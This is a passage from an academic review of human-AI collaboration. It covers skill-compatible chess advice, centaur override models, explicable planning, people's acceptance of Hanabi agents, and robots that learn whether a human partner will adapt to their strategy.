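### Simulations with players of different skill

To estimate $V^H$ and $\pi_H$, Narayanan and colleagues trained a neural network on 256 million positions from online games. The network uses the player's rating to predict the next move and the result. They compared its recommendations with Stockfish's in 100,000 positions at each of five ratings. From each position, the network played out the rest of the game 64 times as a player of that rating.

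The human-value move led to more wins than Stockfish's move at every rating. Its advantage was over 2 percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 points for those rated 2400. Stronger players can follow up more of the engine's moves, so the two recommendations have more similar effects for them.

In full games, the better method depended on how often the assistant acted. For players rated 800, choosing by human value did better than Stockfish even when the assistant made up to half of the moves. For players rated 2400, it did better only when the assistant made up to about 5% of the moves. Stockfish did better when the assistant acted more often than that, for the same reason that move A becomes better when the program is likely to make the later moves.

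The assistant also tended to help players of different ratings in different kinds of position. With players rated 800, it often acted when the opponent's king was exposed, perhaps because beginners struggle to turn an attack into checkmate. This pattern was weaker among better players.

These simulations are biased in the method's favour, because the same network chose the moves and then simulated the person. Only tests with real players could show whether the network's predictions about people were right.

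### A test with 20 players

Narayanan and colleagues recruited 20 people through local chess clubs, with ratings from 800 to 2400. Each played 30 games. A third of the games started after a typical human move, a third after Stockfish's move and a third after the human-value move. The participant then finished the game against a program that imitated a player at the rating level the position came from. Each player had three minutes, plus two seconds per move.

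People rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the human-value move than after either of the other moves (p < 0.001). In the lowest-rated group, the human-value move's advantage over Stockfish's move was more than 35 percentage points. Among the strongest players, the human-value and Stockfish moves did about equally well.

The size of the gain is a poor guide to ordinary games, because Narayanan and colleagues chose positions where their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points over both alternatives. In randomly chosen positions, the predicted advantage over Stockfish was between 0.3 and 2.5 points, which they say could take tens of thousands of games to detect. The study shows that some engine moves leave weaker players much worse off than a more manageable move would, but not that such moves are common.

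The result for the strongest players also shows that the model can be wrong. It predicted an advantage of at least 20 points for them too, but they coped with Stockfish's positions much better than expected. Selecting positions with large predicted gains may have made such an error more likely, because some of those predictions were large only by mistake.

Participants could not reject the assistant's move, because it was already on the board when they started. In real use, someone might ignore a recommendation or follow it without understanding why. An assistant can leave more of the decision to the person by offering several options. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes a system in which an AI agent uses its estimate of each action to narrow the options and the person makes the final choice, as in hand and brain.

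### Learning a person's limits while helping

*Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) is about centaurs, which it defines as a human and an AI system that act together as one decision-maker. At each step, the AI proposes an action and the person either allows it or replaces it with another. Replacing it takes the person some effort, $c$.

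The AI is not given $c$ or the person's limits, so it assigns a probability to each possible combination and updates these probabilities when the person allows or overrides an action. When choosing its next proposal, it considers both how much the proposal would help and what the person's response would reveal about them.

In the version that Çelikok and colleagues tested, the person expects the AI to agree with them from the next step onwards. They override the AI when

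$$V(s) - Q(s, a_M) > c$$

Here $V(s)$ is what the person expects from their own best action, and $Q(s, a_M)$ is what they expect after the AI's proposed action $a_M$. Both reflect the person's view of the task, including any errors in it. If someone thinks they will lose 0.15 by accepting a proposed detour and 0.21 by overriding it, they will let it happen.

Çelikok and colleagues' main example is a person who wants to eat at a vegan restaurant but gives in to temptation when passing a doughnut shop. They represent this by dividing the value of a reward $t$ steps away by $1 + \gamma t$, where $\gamma$ measures how strongly the person favours the near future. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1, the doughnut gives a reward of 6 and the vegan meal gives a reward of 10. When the doughnut is one step away and the meal is four steps away, the doughnut is worth 3 and the meal is worth 2, so the person stops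 for the doughnut. Five steps earlier, the doughnut was worth about 0.86 and the meal was worth 1, so the person intended to drive past the shop.

An AI driver that takes the shortest route goes past the doughnut shop, where the person takes control. Another route avoids the shop but is two steps longer. The shorter route is fine for someone who can resist the doughnut, but the longer one is better for this person, for the same reason that move B was better in chess.

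In simulations, the result depended on $c$, the penalty for overriding the AI. When $c$ was 0.2 or less, the person always took control and got the doughnut. When it was 0.4 or more, the AI could take the shortest route because overriding it wasn't worth the penalty. Between these values, the AI first tried the shortest route and the person overrode it. The AI then switched to the detour, which the person allowed.

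A second test had a simulated person collect food and repair a shelter on a grid. Every move had a 10% chance of failing, but the person believed that diagonal moves always failed and that other moves failed 55% of the time. The AI inferred this belief within about ten of the 100 steps. The pair then did better than both the person alone and an AI that ignored the person's view and kept getting overridden. When Çelikok and colleagues swapped their beliefs, so that the AI was wrong and the person was right, the AI learned from the overrides and performed about as well as the person.

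Helping becomes harder when the person and the AI disagree about what they have observed. In another example, a rover has to collect good rocks and leave bad ones. The AI knows that the rover's sensor works well from a distance, but the person thinks it is unreliable and would drive to every rock. The AI could measure the same rock repeatedly until the person is convinced, but this might take longer than driving to them all. The best the team can do may then be to follow the person's plan, even though it is slower than trusting the sensor.

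All the people in these tests were simulated, and each had a type of limit that the AI was designed to look for. In the restaurant task, the AI also knew that the person preferred the vegan meal. With a real person, it would first have to work out whether stopping for a doughnut was a lapse or what they wanted. As the work on inferring rewards shows, the AI often can't tell this from behaviour alone.

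### Accommodating a limit or helping the person past it

The human value function treats a person's ability as fixed, so it favours moves that suit the person's current limits even when they could learn to overcome them. Suppose the chess player from the opening example wins 40% of their first five games with move A, then improves and wins 80%. Compared with always playing B, they can expect one fewer win over the first five games and one more over the next five. Teaching A is worthwhile if they will play more than ten games and do improve, but B is better for a single important game.

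Advice can in principle improve the current result and also show the person something they can use later. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan et al., 2024) studied advice in *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and move at the same time. The advisor in the study suggested moves, messages to other players or both. It was based on Cicero, an AI system that plays the game better than most people and can negotiate in ordinary language.

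The study covered 12 games with 41 human players. On each turn, a random draw decided what kind of advice each player received, if any. Players with no experience accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves, while experienced players accepted 6.4%. In five games, beginners received both kinds of advice. Only one beginner was eliminated, and in the other four games the beginners finished with more territory than they started with.

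Players gained slightly more territory on turns with both kinds of advice than on turns with none, but had worse results on turns with message advice alone. The comparison is imprecise because advice on one turn can affect play on the next. The advice also didn't always fit the player's plan. For example, the advisor might recommend attacking a country the player wanted as an ally. Gu and colleagues suspect this happened because the advisor was suggesting what Cicero would do. They did not test whether getting advice made players better when they later played without it.

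Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, ran such a test with puzzles from the last stages of Othello, a game in which players place black or white discs on a 64-square board and try to finish with more discs than their opponent. During the first puzzle, 111 people could talk to an AI assistant and another 100 had no assistant. The assistant knew the best next move and would reveal it if asked. Everyone then solved two similar puzzles alone.

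The assistant clearly helped on the first puzzle, which people finished with an average of 27.3 discs with it and 21.5 without it. Li and colleagues found no reliable benefit once the assistant was gone. On the later puzzles, people who had used it had only 0.25 more discs than the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more.

People who more often asked the assistant for the next move did better on the first puzzle (a correlation of 0.38) but worse on the later ones (−0.22). Those who more often explained their own thinking did no better on the first puzzle but better on the later ones (0.36). One player justified a risky move by saying that the opponent couldn't take the corner next to it. The assistant pointed out that discs can also be trapped diagonally, a rule the player had missed. Players who only ask for the next move don't reveal such misunderstandings.

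People who explained their thinking in at least 40% of their messages finished the later puzzles with 1.78 more discs per game than the group with no assistant. They may simply have studied the board more carefully to begin with. The relationship remained after Li and colleagues adjusted for whether a player's first move was correct, how confident the player was in it and how the player rated their own skill. But these measures barely predicted later scores even in the group with no assistant, so they may have missed differences in ability.

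The assistant's design may also matter. Li and colleagues cite work by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted access to a language model improved people's performance during practice but worsened it afterwards. An assistant designed for teaching avoided much of this harm. In the Othello study, players chose whether to explain their thinking, so the study cannot show that explaining made them better. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign some players to an assistant that asks for their reasoning before it reveals a move.

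## Which AI strategies people accept

Acceptance is a person's willingness to work with an AI teammate and its strategy. Researchers measure it with ratings, by letting people choose a partner, or by recording whether people do what the AI proposes. It is easy to confuse with four other things:

| Quantity | Meaning | How it can differ from acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Expecting the AI to help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain | A chess player trusts a partner to win but finds its style dull. |
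| Understanding | Knowing what the AI is trying to do and what it will do next | A Hanabi player can tell that a partner is about to waste a card and wishes for a different partner. |
| Compliance | Doing what the AI proposes | A courier follows the AI's route because the employer requires it. |
| Team score | How well the team does | A player scores equally well with two partners but wants only one of them back. |

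The definition of trust follows one by the researchers Lee and See, which Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) adopted in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. Compliance measures acceptance well only when people are free to refuse.

People's ratings of how cooperative an AI seems overlap with their ratings of how acceptable it is. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire on how cooperative a partner seems, which asks, for example, whether the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve. Among 133 drivers who rated Tesla's trip planner, scores on this questionnaire had a correlation of 0.64 with acceptance, so either one accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

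People may also rate an AI teammate more highly when they win. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, people who won at hand and brain gave their AI teammate an average trust score of 3.36 out of 6, compared with 2.44 for those who lost or drew. The difference could be due to chance, since there were only 21 games. Still, anyone comparing the ratings of two agents needs to check whether people won more often with one of them.

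### Explicability and its cost

An AI's best available plan can still look wrong to a person watching it. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) describes a self-driving car that changes lanes with sharp, precisely calculated movements. These may be the best movements for the car because it senses and steers better than a person, but they look reckless to a passenger who assumes it has a human driver's abilities.

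Kulkarni and colleagues call a plan explicable if it is close to what the observer expects. They want the AI to weigh this closeness against the plan's cost, by choosing the plan $\pi$ that minimises

$$c(\pi) + \delta(\pi, \pi_E)$$

Here $c(\pi)$ is the cost of the plan, $\pi_E$ is the plan the observer expects, and $\delta$ is a penalty that grows with the distance between $\pi$ and $\pi_E$. Suppose a sharp lane change costs 3 and a gradual one, which the passenger expects, costs 8. If the penalty for the sharp change is 10, its total is 13, so the car changes lanes gradually, which costs 5 more than the sharp change would without the penalty. If the penalty is 4, the total is 7 and the car makes the sharp change. Explicability differs from skill-compatibility, which depends on whether the person can carry on after a move rather than on how the move looks.

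Measuring the distance between two plans by their actions alone can miss differences in order. A driver who signals and then changes lanes takes the same actions as one who changes lanes and then signals, so the distance between their plans would be zero. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore also compared the sequence of situations in each plan and the links where one action makes the next one possible. They asked 20 licensed drivers to label each action in simulated journeys as explicable or not, then trained a program to predict the share of explicable actions from the distances.

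Ten people scored plans for 13 new driving problems. They scored the explicable plan higher than the most efficient plan on every problem, although it was less efficient on seven of them. A second test used a delivery robot whose most efficient plans put drinks and electronic devices on the same tray. The explicable plans used separate trips, so they were less efficient whenever there was a drink to deliver.

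The objection to the shared tray was reasonable, because a drink could spill on the devices. The robot's cost calculation apparently left out this risk, so a surprising plan may mean that the AI has the wrong costs. Observers also expect different things. When Kulkarni and colleagues asked whether a car should signal automatically as it drifts from the centre of its lane, 11 of 20 drivers said no, and the researchers left the question out of their model.

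For teams with a capacity mismatch, a more basic problem is that the method assumes the person can search far enough to find the best plan. It defines the expected plan, $\pi_E$, as the best plan for the robot as the person imagines it. In the Wall of Fire game, a novice knows the exact cost of each move but still would not expect a partner to step into the fire. To predict this surprise, an AI would have to calculate $\pi_E$ with a planner that searches only as far as the person does.

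An AI can also keep an unexpected plan and explain it. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) treats explanations as a complement to expected behaviour, since both narrow the gap between what the robot does and what the user thinks it will do. Kulkarni and colleagues warn that explanations can overload someone who is already busy.

### Hanabi partners that people liked

Observers in the driving and delivery tests judged the car or robot by watching it and never had to work with it. Experiments with Hanabi come closer to measuring acceptance. In a 2021 study, Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two agents, without telling them which was which. SmartBot follows handwritten rules based on common human conventions, while Other-Play is a learned agent trained not to rely on arbitrary choices, such as which colour carries a special meaning. Scores with the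 two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question. Because the study used only one agent of each kind, it could not show whether people disliked learned agents in general or only Other-Play.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) followed this with a study of eight agents and 241 people, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. Each person played four games with each of two randomly assigned agents, and the first game with each was practice. Participants knew the agents only as the first and second bot. They received $5 plus $1 for each point of their average score.

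After each set of games, participants rated their agreement with several statements on seven-point scales. Siu and colleagues added six of the answers together to get a teamwork rating, which they report as running from 0 to 35. The six statements covered good teamwork, trust, predictability, expected future performance, and whether the person and the bot understood each other's intentions. The rating therefore mixes acceptance with trust and understanding. At the end, participants also said which of their two partners they preferred.

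Before the human experiment, the researchers had the agents play 125 games in each pairing. The table gives each agent's average score with a copy of itself and with other kinds of agents. The last two columns show the share of turns on which the agent threw away a card that its information showed was playable, and the share on which it played a card that its information showed would not fit.

| Agent | Type | Score with a copy | Score with other agents | Threw away a playable card | Played an unplayable card |
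|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandomBot | Random legal moves | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| HolmesBot | Rules | 20.7 | 6.2 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| SmartBot | Rules | 23.3 | 10.4 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Other-Play | Learned | 23.9 | 16.4 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Any-Play | Learned | 23.1 | 16.1 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Off-belief, level 1 | Learned | 21.3 | 12.5 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Off-belief, level 2 | Learned | 23.4 | 14.8 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
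| Off-belief, level 4 | Learned | 24.2 | 13.5 | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Off-belief learning is a training method that discourages private conventions. At level 1, an agent acts roughly on the information the game has directly revealed and infers nothing from its partner's choices. An agent at each higher level assumes that its partner plays like an agent one level below.

The off-belief agents received some of the highest teamwork ratings, so people can rate learned agents as highly as rule-based ones, or higher. People also scored higher with the off-belief agents than with Other-Play and Any-Play, which had the best scores with other kinds of AI agents but received low ratings from people. SmartBot and Other-Play received similar teamwork ratings. Siu and colleagues describe this as largely in line with their earlier study, but participants in that study clearly preferred SmartBot, and the larger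 study does not clearly confirm this.

### Scores and ratings

Siu and colleagues then calculated how closely each measure was related to the teamwork rating, with and without RandomBot.

| Measure | All eight agents | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the human partner | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with other kinds of agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
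| Variety of the agent's moves | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Instantaneous coordination | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Throwing away a playable card | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing an unplayable card | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Playing a playable card | 0.42 | 0.17 |

RandomBot strongly affects the results because it is extreme on many of these measures. People rated it worst and it hardly scores, so including it makes almost any sign of competence look like a good predictor of ratings. Without RandomBot, the score that people achieved with an agent accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings, down from 12%.

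Siu and colleagues conclude that several measures taken without any people predict ratings better than the human-AI score does. However, a person's score comes from a few games and depends on the shuffle and on their own skill, while the other measures are averages over many games, so luck weakens the correlation for the human-AI score more. The averages, in turn, have only one value per agent. Although the participants gave 482 ratings, the study can therefore compare these measures across only eight agents, or seven without RandomBot.

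Instantaneous coordination, the measure most closely related to ratings, is

$$IC = I\big(a_t^A;\; a_{t+1}^B\big)$$

The mutual information between one player's action at time $t$ and the partner's next action is zero if the first action gives no clue to the second, and high if it makes the second easy to guess. Agents in the middle of the range received the highest ratings. The off-belief agents had values between 0.16 and 0.33, while RandomBot had 0.02 and the poorly rated Any-Play and HolmesBot had about 0.44 and 0.45. Siu and colleagues suggest that very high values come from relying too much on immediate responses and too little on plans that take several turns.

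Siu and colleagues expected such a peak, so they fitted a curve to this measure and straight lines to all the others. A curve can fit a handful of agents more closely than a line can, which may explain part of its advantage. The agents also differed in many ways. The researchers tried to analyse all the measures together, but they were too closely related to give a stable result. The study therefore can't show which property of an agent people were responding to.

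In other recent experiments, ratings rose with scores, or at least did not fall substantially. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a study with 119 participants, an agent that adapted to its partner scored higher than two comparison agents, and people rated it more fluent and trustworthy than one of them. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) reports that its agent scored better without receiving substantially worse ratings for fluency, trust and satisfaction. Participants rated the agents after playing, so a good result may have raised the ratings, or the same behaviour may have improved both scores and ratings.

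Attig and colleagues also used Hanabi, with 94 students who each played two games with another person and two with each of two agents. Students rated their human partners' cooperativeness at 4.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 6. A rule-based agent called Piers, derived from human play, got 3.7, and Rainbow, a learned agent that had trained only with Piers, got 2.4. Students found out whether each partner was human after playing but before rating it, so the label may explain some of the small gap between people and Piers, but it can't explain the much larger gap between the two agents. Rainbow may have played worse, since agents trained with a single partner usually make more mistakes with others. Its low rating and the high ratings of the off-belief agents suggest that how an agent learns affects people's ratings more than whether it learns.

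### Plainly bad moves

A move is dominated if another available move gives a better result whatever the partner does. Siu and colleagues looked for moves that are dominated within a single turn, such as discarding a card that the agent's information shows is playable. To find out what people objected to, they added a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable". They told participants that pressing it would not change the partner's behaviour, and deliberately gave no examples of questionable moves.

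When people pressed the button after a discard, 13% of the time the agent had thrown away a card it knew was playable. When they pressed it after a played card, 43% of the time the agent had known the card would not fit. Most agents made such plays in only about 1% of their turns in games with other agents, so people were clearly singling out these plays. The 13% is harder to interpret because RandomBot's games alone could produce a share of this size if people often pressed the button in them. RandomBot threw away playable cards in 4.1% of its turns, and discards are only a fraction of all turns.

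These percentages also leave out most of the complaints. The move was not dominated in this narrow sense in 87% of the clicks after discards and 57% of those after played cards. Some of these moves may have been ordinary mistakes, and others may have had a purpose the person could not see.

Siu and colleagues report that, without RandomBot, each additional percentage point of playable cards thrown away is associated with a 9-point fall in the teamwork rating, about a quarter of the scale. That figure is an extrapolation, because the other seven agents' rates run only from 0 to about 0.5%. Over that range, the fitted line falls by about 4.5 points. If the line continued to RandomBot's rate of 4.1%, the rating would fall by 37 points, more than the whole scale.

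Siu and colleagues write that the extra discards cause the drop, but they did not vary how often any agent discarded. Apart from RandomBot, the agents with the highest discard rates are HolmesBot and SmartBot, the only two that follow handwritten rules, so the line may partly reflect another difference between rule-based and learned agents.

The result for playing unplayable cards depends on which agents the analysis includes. With all eight, agents that played them more often had higher ratings. RandomBot and HolmesBot rarely played them, probably because they lose so quickly that they seldom learn which cards are unplayable. Without these two, ratings fall by about 6.5 points for each percentage-point increase in the rate of unplayable cards. The remaining six agents' rates differ by only 0.4 percentage points, so this figure is an extrapolation too. The direction of both results is plausible,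 and the button presses support it, but designers should not use either slope to decide how heavily to penalise bad moves in training.

### Moves that only look bad

Siu and colleagues suggest that people's acceptance of an AI's moves is connected to how far ahead they can plan. In their explanation, experienced people can recognise dominated moves, but only over a short horizon. A move that gives something up now and helps only much later would therefore look dominated to them. Siu and colleagues compare this to "Move 37" in AlphaGo's Go match against Lee Sedol, which observers first took for a mistake and later saw as decisive. In a team, such a move might damage trust even though it helps, so they suggest training the AI to avoid such moves or explaining them to people beforehand.

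The study did not test this explanation. It counted moves that were bad within a single turn, most of which would also look bad to someone with unlimited foresight. People who dislike mistakes would therefore give the same ratings as people who reject anything beyond their planning horizon.

The gem maps of Eluchans and colleagues would allow a direct test, because a computer can calculate how many gems ahead someone must look to see that a step is right. Participants would first solve maps alone, so that researchers could estimate how far ahead each person plans. They would then watch several AI partners start routes on new maps. Each partner would pass the nearest gem and go to a more distant one, and these detours would be equally long but differ in whether and when they paid off:

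- One partner's detours would pay off two gems later.
- Another's would pay off six gems later, with the same final score.
- A third partner's detours would be mistakes that never paid off.

Participants would press a button if a detour looked questionable, before seeing its result. Later they would choose a partner for a paid round. The AI partners would finish the test routes themselves, so that participants would not object to a detour just because they could not continue the route after it.

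If limited planning causes the objections, someone who looks three gems ahead should reject the six-gem detours about as often as the mistakes, but rarely reject the two-gem detours. Someone who looks seven gems ahead should reject only the mistakes. People who dislike any departure from the nearest gem would reject all three kinds equally often, no matter how far ahead they plan.

Estimates of one person's planning depth are uncertain, so the researchers should also try to change how far ahead people plan. Time pressure shortened people's planning in the disk task, so it should make them reject more of the useful detours. Showing them the next six gems on the AI's route should make them reject fewer.

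### Showing what the AI will do next

In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler display in *Overcooked*. They trained a separate program to predict an AI partner's next three actions from records of its earlier play, then showed the predictions as arrows and icons in the game's kitchen. The method also works for an agent that produces one action at a time and has no plan to display.

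One group of the 87 participants saw the predictions, a second saw random predictions and a third saw none. Everyone played in five kitchens with two partners, one trained by self-play and the other trained with a varied population of agents.

The predictions raised scores significantly in four of the five kitchens, with both partners. Random predictions did not help, so the benefit came from the information and not from having arrows on the screen. In the fifth kitchen, one player could fill the pots while the other served the soup, and their routes hardly crossed. Most teams worked this way whether or not they saw predictions, so the display had little to improve.

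People who saw the real predictions scored more and also said they could anticipate their partner better, but they reported no greater satisfaction with it. Wang and colleagues had expected no difference in satisfaction because the partners were the same in all three groups. Each person saw only one type of display and had nothing to compare it with, so the ratings could have missed a small improvement.

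In games with people, 60% to 87% of the predicted actions were correct, depending on the kitchen and the partner. Accuracy was usually lower than in games with other AI agents, probably because people led the partner into situations that were missing from the training records. The predictions were still accurate enough to help. A display like this shows people what their partner is likely to do, so they don't have to reason about the partner themselves.

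The display showed only the AI's next three actions, which covered 0.6 seconds of play, since a round of 400 steps lasted 80 seconds. The arrows could show that the AI was about to walk round the left side of a counter, which helped people keep out of its way. They could not show why it was passing one pot to reach another, or how this would help the team 20 steps later. The experiment is good evidence that people coordinate better when they can see a partner's immediate intentions, but weak evidence that they can work with a strategy they could not have inferred. Testing that would require a display that also shows where the plan leads.

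## When people switch to the AI's strategy

People sometimes go along with a strategy they would not have chosen, and an AI may have to find out during the task whether its partner will do so. Adaptability is the probability that a person switches to the AI's strategy when the two disagree. Robotics researchers have studied it closely because two partners holding the same object cannot follow different strategies.

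*Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues) uses the example of a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. They can turn it clockwise, which leaves the robot facing the door, or anticlockwise, which leaves the robot facing the room. Clockwise is better because it gives the robot's sensor a view of the exit, but the person doesn't know this and may prefer anticlockwise. If they push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

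A robot that always follows the person will often carry the table the worse way, while one that never gives in may lose the person's trust. Nikolaidis and colleagues propose mutual adaptation, in which the robot tries the better way, watches how the person responds, and gives in if the person seems unlikely to switch.

### A person who remembers only the last few steps

Their bounded-memory adaptation model makes three assumptions about the person:

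- At any moment, the person follows one complete way of doing the task, such as turning the table anticlockwise all the way.
- The person remembers only the last $k$ steps, and assumes that the robot is following whichever way it followed most often in those steps.
- If the robot's way differs from the person's, the person switches to it with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise carries on as before.

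The number $\alpha$ is the person's adaptability. The memory limit is a form of bounded rationality that applies to what the partner has done.

The designer chooses $k$ rather than measuring anyone's memory. In a pilot study with 30 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues set $k$ to 1. In 23% of the sessions, the person and the robot switched strategies at the same time and still disagreed, like two pedestrians who step aside in the same direction. The person then returned to their original strategy, which the robot had just tried. With a memory of one step, the robot treated this as following its lead and wrongly classed the person as adaptable. With $k$ set to 3, it detected that the person had gone back to an old preference.

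### Inferring adaptability from refusals

The robot starts by assigning equal probability to five possible values of a new person's adaptability, $\alpha$, ranging from 0 to 1. The person refuses to switch with probability $1-\alpha$, so each refusal makes the low values more likely under Bayes' rule.

| Refusals so far | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Chance of switching next time |
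|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 17% |
| 3 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 0% | 11.5% |

The last column is the average of the five values, weighted by their probabilities. The robot's planner uses these probabilities to compare courses of action, including ones it would take mainly to learn more about the person.

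### When the robot should stop insisting

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.3 and that each disagreement gives the person an independent chance to switch. The probability that they have switched after three disagreements is

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66$$

This seems to favour insisting three times, but the table doesn't move during a disagreement. In simulations by Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, the better way earns 20 points, the worse way earns 15, and rewards lose 10% of their value for each step of delay. In a simplified version, the robot sees the person's answer to each disagreement before it decides whether to insist again. Let $R_A$ be the reward for the better way, $R_B$ the reward for the worse way, and $\gamma$ the share of its value that a reward keeps after one step. One more disagreement is then worthwhile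 if

$$\gamma\,\big[\alpha R_A + (1-\alpha) R_B\big] > R_B$$

With these rewards, the robot should insist only if $\alpha$ is above one third. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, it should give way at once and take the 15 points. A robot that insisted up to three times would average 14.7 points, even though the person would switch about two times in three.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the better way were worth 40 points, insisting would be worthwhile for any $\alpha$ above about 7%. If each disagreement also took away a point for lost trust, the original threshold would rise from 33% to 56%.

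A robot that starts with the beliefs in the table estimates a 50% chance that the person will switch, so it should insist once if the better way is worth 20 points and the person's way 15. After one refusal, its estimate falls to 25%, and it should give way. If the better way were worth 40 points, it should keep insisting until the fifth refusal. How long the robot insists therefore depends heavily on its starting beliefs, and a robot that expected most people to refuse might never insist at all.

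### Carrying a table

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) reports an online experiment with 69 people. Participants clicked a button to choose which way to turn a table with a robot. If the robot had chosen the same direction, they saw a video of the table turning. If not, they saw a message that they and the robot had disagreed. The researchers encouraged people to prefer the worse direction by telling them the table was already turned slightly that way, and excluded anyone who preferred the robot's direction from the start.

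Each participant worked with one of three robots. The fixed robot always turned the table the better way. The mutually adaptive robot estimated $\alpha$ and gave way to people who seemed unlikely to switch. The third robot used cross-training, in which the person and the robot swap roles so the robot can learn what the person prefers.

In the last round, 57% of people with the mutually adaptive robot finished the task the better way, compared with 26% of those with the cross-trained robot (p = 0.036). Everyone with the fixed robot switched, because they could not finish otherwise. People trusted the mutually adaptive robot more than the fixed one, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.048), and the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction. One participant called the fixed robot "stubborn". Others made excuses for the robot, saying, for example, that it probably could not move backwards.

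Nikolaidis and colleagues expected that people who at first refused the robot's strategy would come to trust the robot and then switch. They tested this with 43 people who did the task in two parts, and reset the robot's estimate of $\alpha$ in between. Trust did rise among those who had refused, but only 13% of them switched in the second part. Their confidence in their own ability had also risen, perhaps because they had just completed the task their own way.

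People who refused to switch in one task were also more likely to refuse in another. In one experiment, 58 people each carried the table and then met the robot in a hallway, where the two had to pass on opposite sides. Of those who had refused to switch while carrying the table, 79% refused again in the hallway, compared with half of those who had switched. Behavior in the first task was a weak predictor of behavior in the second, accounting for about 12% of the variation.

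People's explanations show why $\alpha$ is not a fixed trait. The robot had given way to those who refused in the table task, which taught them to refuse, and many expected it to give way again. One wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." The model leaves out this kind of reasoning about what the partner will do next.

A robot can also misjudge people by relying on a group's average adaptability, $\alpha$. In a separate hallway experiment with 65 people, 48% switched sides. The robot's final estimates of $\alpha$ averaged 0.85 for those who switched and 0.07 for those who did not, or about 0.44 overall. If everyone had an $\alpha$ of 0.44, about 82% would switch within three disagreements. In a group split between 0.85 and 0.07, only about 58% would, and further insistence would mostly annoy people who were unlikely to switch. This calculation is rough because the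 robot's estimates depend on the same choices that divided people into the two groups.

### Sharing control of a robot arm

In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), 51 people used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards one of two bottles. The robot decides where the arm goes, so the person's joystick movements are only requests. Unlike in the table example, disagreement doesn't stop the task, and a robot rewarded only for reaching the better bottle would ignore the person. To prevent this, the researchers gave the robot a penalty of 0.32 points for each step on which it appeared to follow a different goal from the person's. The better bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10. Ignoring delay, one more disagreement with a person whose adaptability $\alpha$ is known is worthwhile only if $\alpha$ is above 0.32, which is close to the threshold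 in the table example.

Participants first chose a bottle, and the researchers then made the other one the better goal. Everyone did the task three times with one of three robots.

| Robot | What people did | Performance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation: always goes to the better bottle | Their input made no difference to the goal | Highest, by design | Lower than with mutual adaptation (p = 0.010) |
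| Robot adapts: follows the person's goal | 2 of 17 changed goal at some point | Lowest | Not significantly different from mutual adaptation |
| Both adapt | 9 of 16 guided the arm to the better bottle in the last trial, and 12 of 16 did so at least once | In between | Average of 3.94 out of 5 |

Participants rarely switched when the robot simply followed them, which suggests that the mutually adaptive robot's behaviour caused most of the switching. The higher scores of those who switched don't necessarily mean they cleared the table any better, because the score depended only on which bottle the arm reached, and neither bottle had to be easier to lift.

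The trust comparison has another weakness. The researchers told people in the two groups with adaptive robots that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. The people with the robot that never adapted were not warned, so some of their distrust may have come from surprise. The study also had too few people to show that trust was equally high with the two adaptive robots.

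### Commands and claims to know best

A robot can also ask a person to switch. In the speech study, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues tested three versions of the mutually adaptive robot, again on the table task, with 151 online participants. The first used only its movements. The second could also give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise". The third could say, "I think I know the best way of doing the task."

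In the model, a person's compliance, $c$, is the probability that they switch after a command. A separate parameter, $\alpha$, still describes how they respond when the robot only pushes the other way. A claim to know best changes $\alpha$ itself. The robot estimates these quantities as it goes and decides whether to push, speak or give way.

| What the robot could do | People who switched |
|---|---|
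| Move only | 60% |
| Move and say "I think I know the best way" | 79% |
| Move and give commands | 100% |

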